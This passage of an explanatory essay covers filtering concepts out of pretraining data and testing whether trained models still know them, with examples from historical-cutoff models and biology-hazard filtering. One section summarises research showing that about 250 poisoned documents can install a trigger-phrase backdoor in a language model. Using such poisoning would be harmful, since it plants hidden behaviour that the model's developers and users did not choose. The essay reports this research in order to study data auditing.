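If 5 percent of relevant documents have fewer than two listed terms, recall cannot exceed 95 percent, however good the classifier is. If the classifier flags 90 percent of the relevant documents it receives, recall is 85.5 percent. The terms come from specialist documents, so the blocklist is most likely to miss text written in everyday words or in other languages.

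A builder can therefore raise recall by leaving out the classifier, but this removes more harmless biology. The team did this for all of the pretraining data in both of its main filtered models, removing the 8.42 percent of documents that contained enough blocklisted terms. The two models differ in the smaller, more specialised dataset used at the end of training. There, the strong filter used the blocklist alone and removed 9.36 percent of documents, while the weak filter added the classifier and removed 4.96 percent.

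These percentages measure how much text the filters removed, not how much of the relevant text they caught. To estimate how much relevant text remains, an auditor would have to sample the documents that the blocklist let through. If one in 100,000 of those were relevant, a collection of 500 million documents would still contain about 4,600 relevant ones after filtering.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on the measure that mattered to the team, which was questions asked without a list of possible answers. Their general abilities did not decline, and the filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

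Other work suggests that filters of this kind leave relevant knowledge behind. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a weak filter for biology with a strict one that also removes neighbouring subjects. The strict filter left the model worse at biology, so the model had probably learned some biology from the neighbouring documents. The paper proposes a method that keeps the documents but tries to confine what the model learns from them to a part that developers can delete. This removed more knowledge of biology than either filter at the same level of general performance. It can't support an absence claim, since the text stays in the training data.

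### Testing the trained model

Builders of date and biology corpora also test the trained model for knowledge of the excluded concept. A model that shows no knowledge of events after 1913 was probably trained on little text about them. This test can find leaks that a text search missed, and it exposed TypewriterLM's problem with serials. But a model can pass even if its training data contained relevant documents.

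One reason is that the model may know too little for the test to work. The TypewriterLM paper tests several historical models on 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Under the strict standard, a correct answer gives the right year and a true detail not in the question. The relaxed standard requires only the detail.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
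| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, self-instruct version | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM has the best leakage score, but it also answered almost nothing about the period it was trained on. A model that can answer so little could have been trained on text about many later events and still be unable to describe any of them. The model mentioned earlier that produced "Digitized by Google" came from the same developers as TimeCapsuleLLM.

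TypewriterLM's results allow a rough estimate of how much a perfect score would prove. The model gave strictly correct answers about 6.2 percent of the earlier events. Suppose leaked documents covered M later events as thoroughly as the corpus covers the earlier ones. If the answers are independent, the chance that the model gets none of them right is

(1 − 0.062)^M

This falls below 5 percent only when M reaches 47. A few stray volumes cover an event much less thoroughly than a whole library does, so the test would probably miss leaks about many more events than that.

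Another test measures how well the model predicts a text, which does not require it to answer questions. A model that gives the next character a probability of one in eight needs three bits to encode it, and better predictions need fewer bits. Liu used a history compiled after 1840 that covers events before and after that year. For each period, Liu divided Lüshi-1840's bits per character by a modern model's. The ratio was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, an increase by a factor of 1.38. The corresponding factor for modern models is about 1.00.

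Liu then trained smaller models to test how sensitive this ratio is. Adding later court records and other late books lengthened the training file by 2.7 percent and lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, so the test can detect later text that makes up a few percent of a corpus. None of Liu's tests revealed the notes, prefaces and late books that the search for unused signs had found. Liu concludes that contamination is hard to detect this way when there is little of it relative to how much the model doesn't know about the period.

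A model may also have a concept but not show it in a particular test, so an examiner who tries only one format can easily overlook it. When Šekrst asked an instruction-trained model to write its own diary, it described an ordinary human day. When asked to write as a fictional AI, it wrote in the style of an AI in 12 of 25 entries. Removing the hidden markers that separate the user's turns from the model's changed its statements about itself more than any rewording of the questions did. The models in this study have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

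The format of the questions can distort the score too. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. *Deep Ignorance* therefore introduces a version without the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

A filtered model can score higher on the test without being trained on anything true about the subject. The same team trained filtered models on deliberately false text about biological threats, hoping to reduce their knowledge further, but their scores often rose. The team suspects that the text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A failed test is therefore a reason to search the data again, but not proof that the data contained relevant documents.

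In another experiment, the filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. In Sutskever's version of the consciousness test, the examiner's explanation of consciousness is such a passage, so a model that then talks fluently about experience may only be using what the examiner has just told it.

### How few missed documents matter

The figure of 250 documents used earlier for certified bounds comes from a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. They reported that deliberately poisoning training data with about 250 documents can install a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger phrase. In their experiments, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. The number of documents needed stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained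 on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

An attacker writes all of these documents to link the same rare phrase with the same response, and nothing else in the corpus contradicts them. 250 stray diary entries about fear and joy would have no shared pattern like this, so the result does not mean that a model learns an ordinary concept from 250 documents. It also does not mean that 249 documents are harmless. It does suggest that auditors should limit the number of missed documents as well as their share of the corpus, because a tiny share of a very large corpus can be enough for an attack.

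Work on relearning is closer to the case where the excluded concept is an ordinary subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents most related to medicine from a corpus of educational web pages, up to 20 percent of its tokens. They trained models on the rest, then gave them medical research papers and measured how much text each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the full corpus. Their largest filtered model, with about one billion parameters, needed 100,000 tokens, which is about the length of a novel and about 0.0005 percent of the text used for pretraining.

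The experiment does not show that missing even a few dozen papers would make the filtering pointless. The model was trained on the papers all together, after its main training, and the same papers scattered through 20 billion tokens would probably have had less effect. Learning to predict medical prose is also easier than learning medical facts, since much of the improvement can come from matching its vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models on specific knowledge, which may partly explain why they resisted about 300 million tokens of further training.

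Glarou and Jaggi discuss the medical documents that their classifier missed, but they did not measure how many. They used the same classifier to sort some of the text used to evaluate the models, so both the filter and that part of the evaluation could miss a type of medical writing that the classifier fails to recognise.

Relevant sentences in otherwise harmless documents may also matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, and finds that this becomes more effective as models grow. In Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, the largest model trained on token-filtered data needed 230,000 tokens of medical papers to catch up, more than twice as many as with document filtering. Token filtering also made that model somewhat worse at general text, so the comparison is not entirely even.

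Glarou and Jaggi's own method also uses the removed documents as negative examples. Every 50 training steps, one step makes the model worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This might suit a builder who wants an ignorant model, but it would spoil a consciousness experiment, because a model trained to be bad at predicting talk of experience has been exposed to the concept. If it never mentions experience, the training may be the reason.

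Training data can give a model a trait without mentioning it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also developed a preference for owls, although the lists never mentioned them. No decision rule based on a document's content would have flagged the lists.

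The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or a closely matched base model, so it mainly concerns corpora that contain text generated by a model closely related to the one being trained. TypewriterLM was trained from scratch, so the questions that Claude Opus wrote for it are unlikely to have had this effect. Liu used a language model only to label books and kept its output out of the corpus. Because the second model in the owl experiment already had a concept of owls, the experiment shows that a preference can pass through unrelated data, but not that a new concept can.

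Models can also work out some things from indirect evidence. Abhinav Patil and colleagues (2024) used filtered-corpus training, in which they removed every sentence with a particular grammatical construction from the training text. The resulting models could still usually tell correct examples of that construction from incorrect ones, presumably because the models had learned enough from related constructions. This result covers syntax in small models, and grammar is an especially favourable case because nearly every sentence contains some evidence about it. A model trained only on text from before 1913 could not work out when Czechoslovakia became a republic.

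Consciousness probably lies somewhere between grammar and dates. A model might piece together an idea of inner experience from the characters in novels, even if no document met a narrow decision rule. If that model then talked about experience, it would not prove that the filter had missed anything.

A commenter on the LessWrong proposal suggests removing an unrelated concept, such as love, from a second corpus as a control, then testing how readily a model trained on that corpus recovers it. If models recovered the concept of consciousness about as easily as love, the result would be better evidence of how models learn than of whether they are conscious. The comparison is fair only if both filters have similar recall, so the builders would have to measure recall first.
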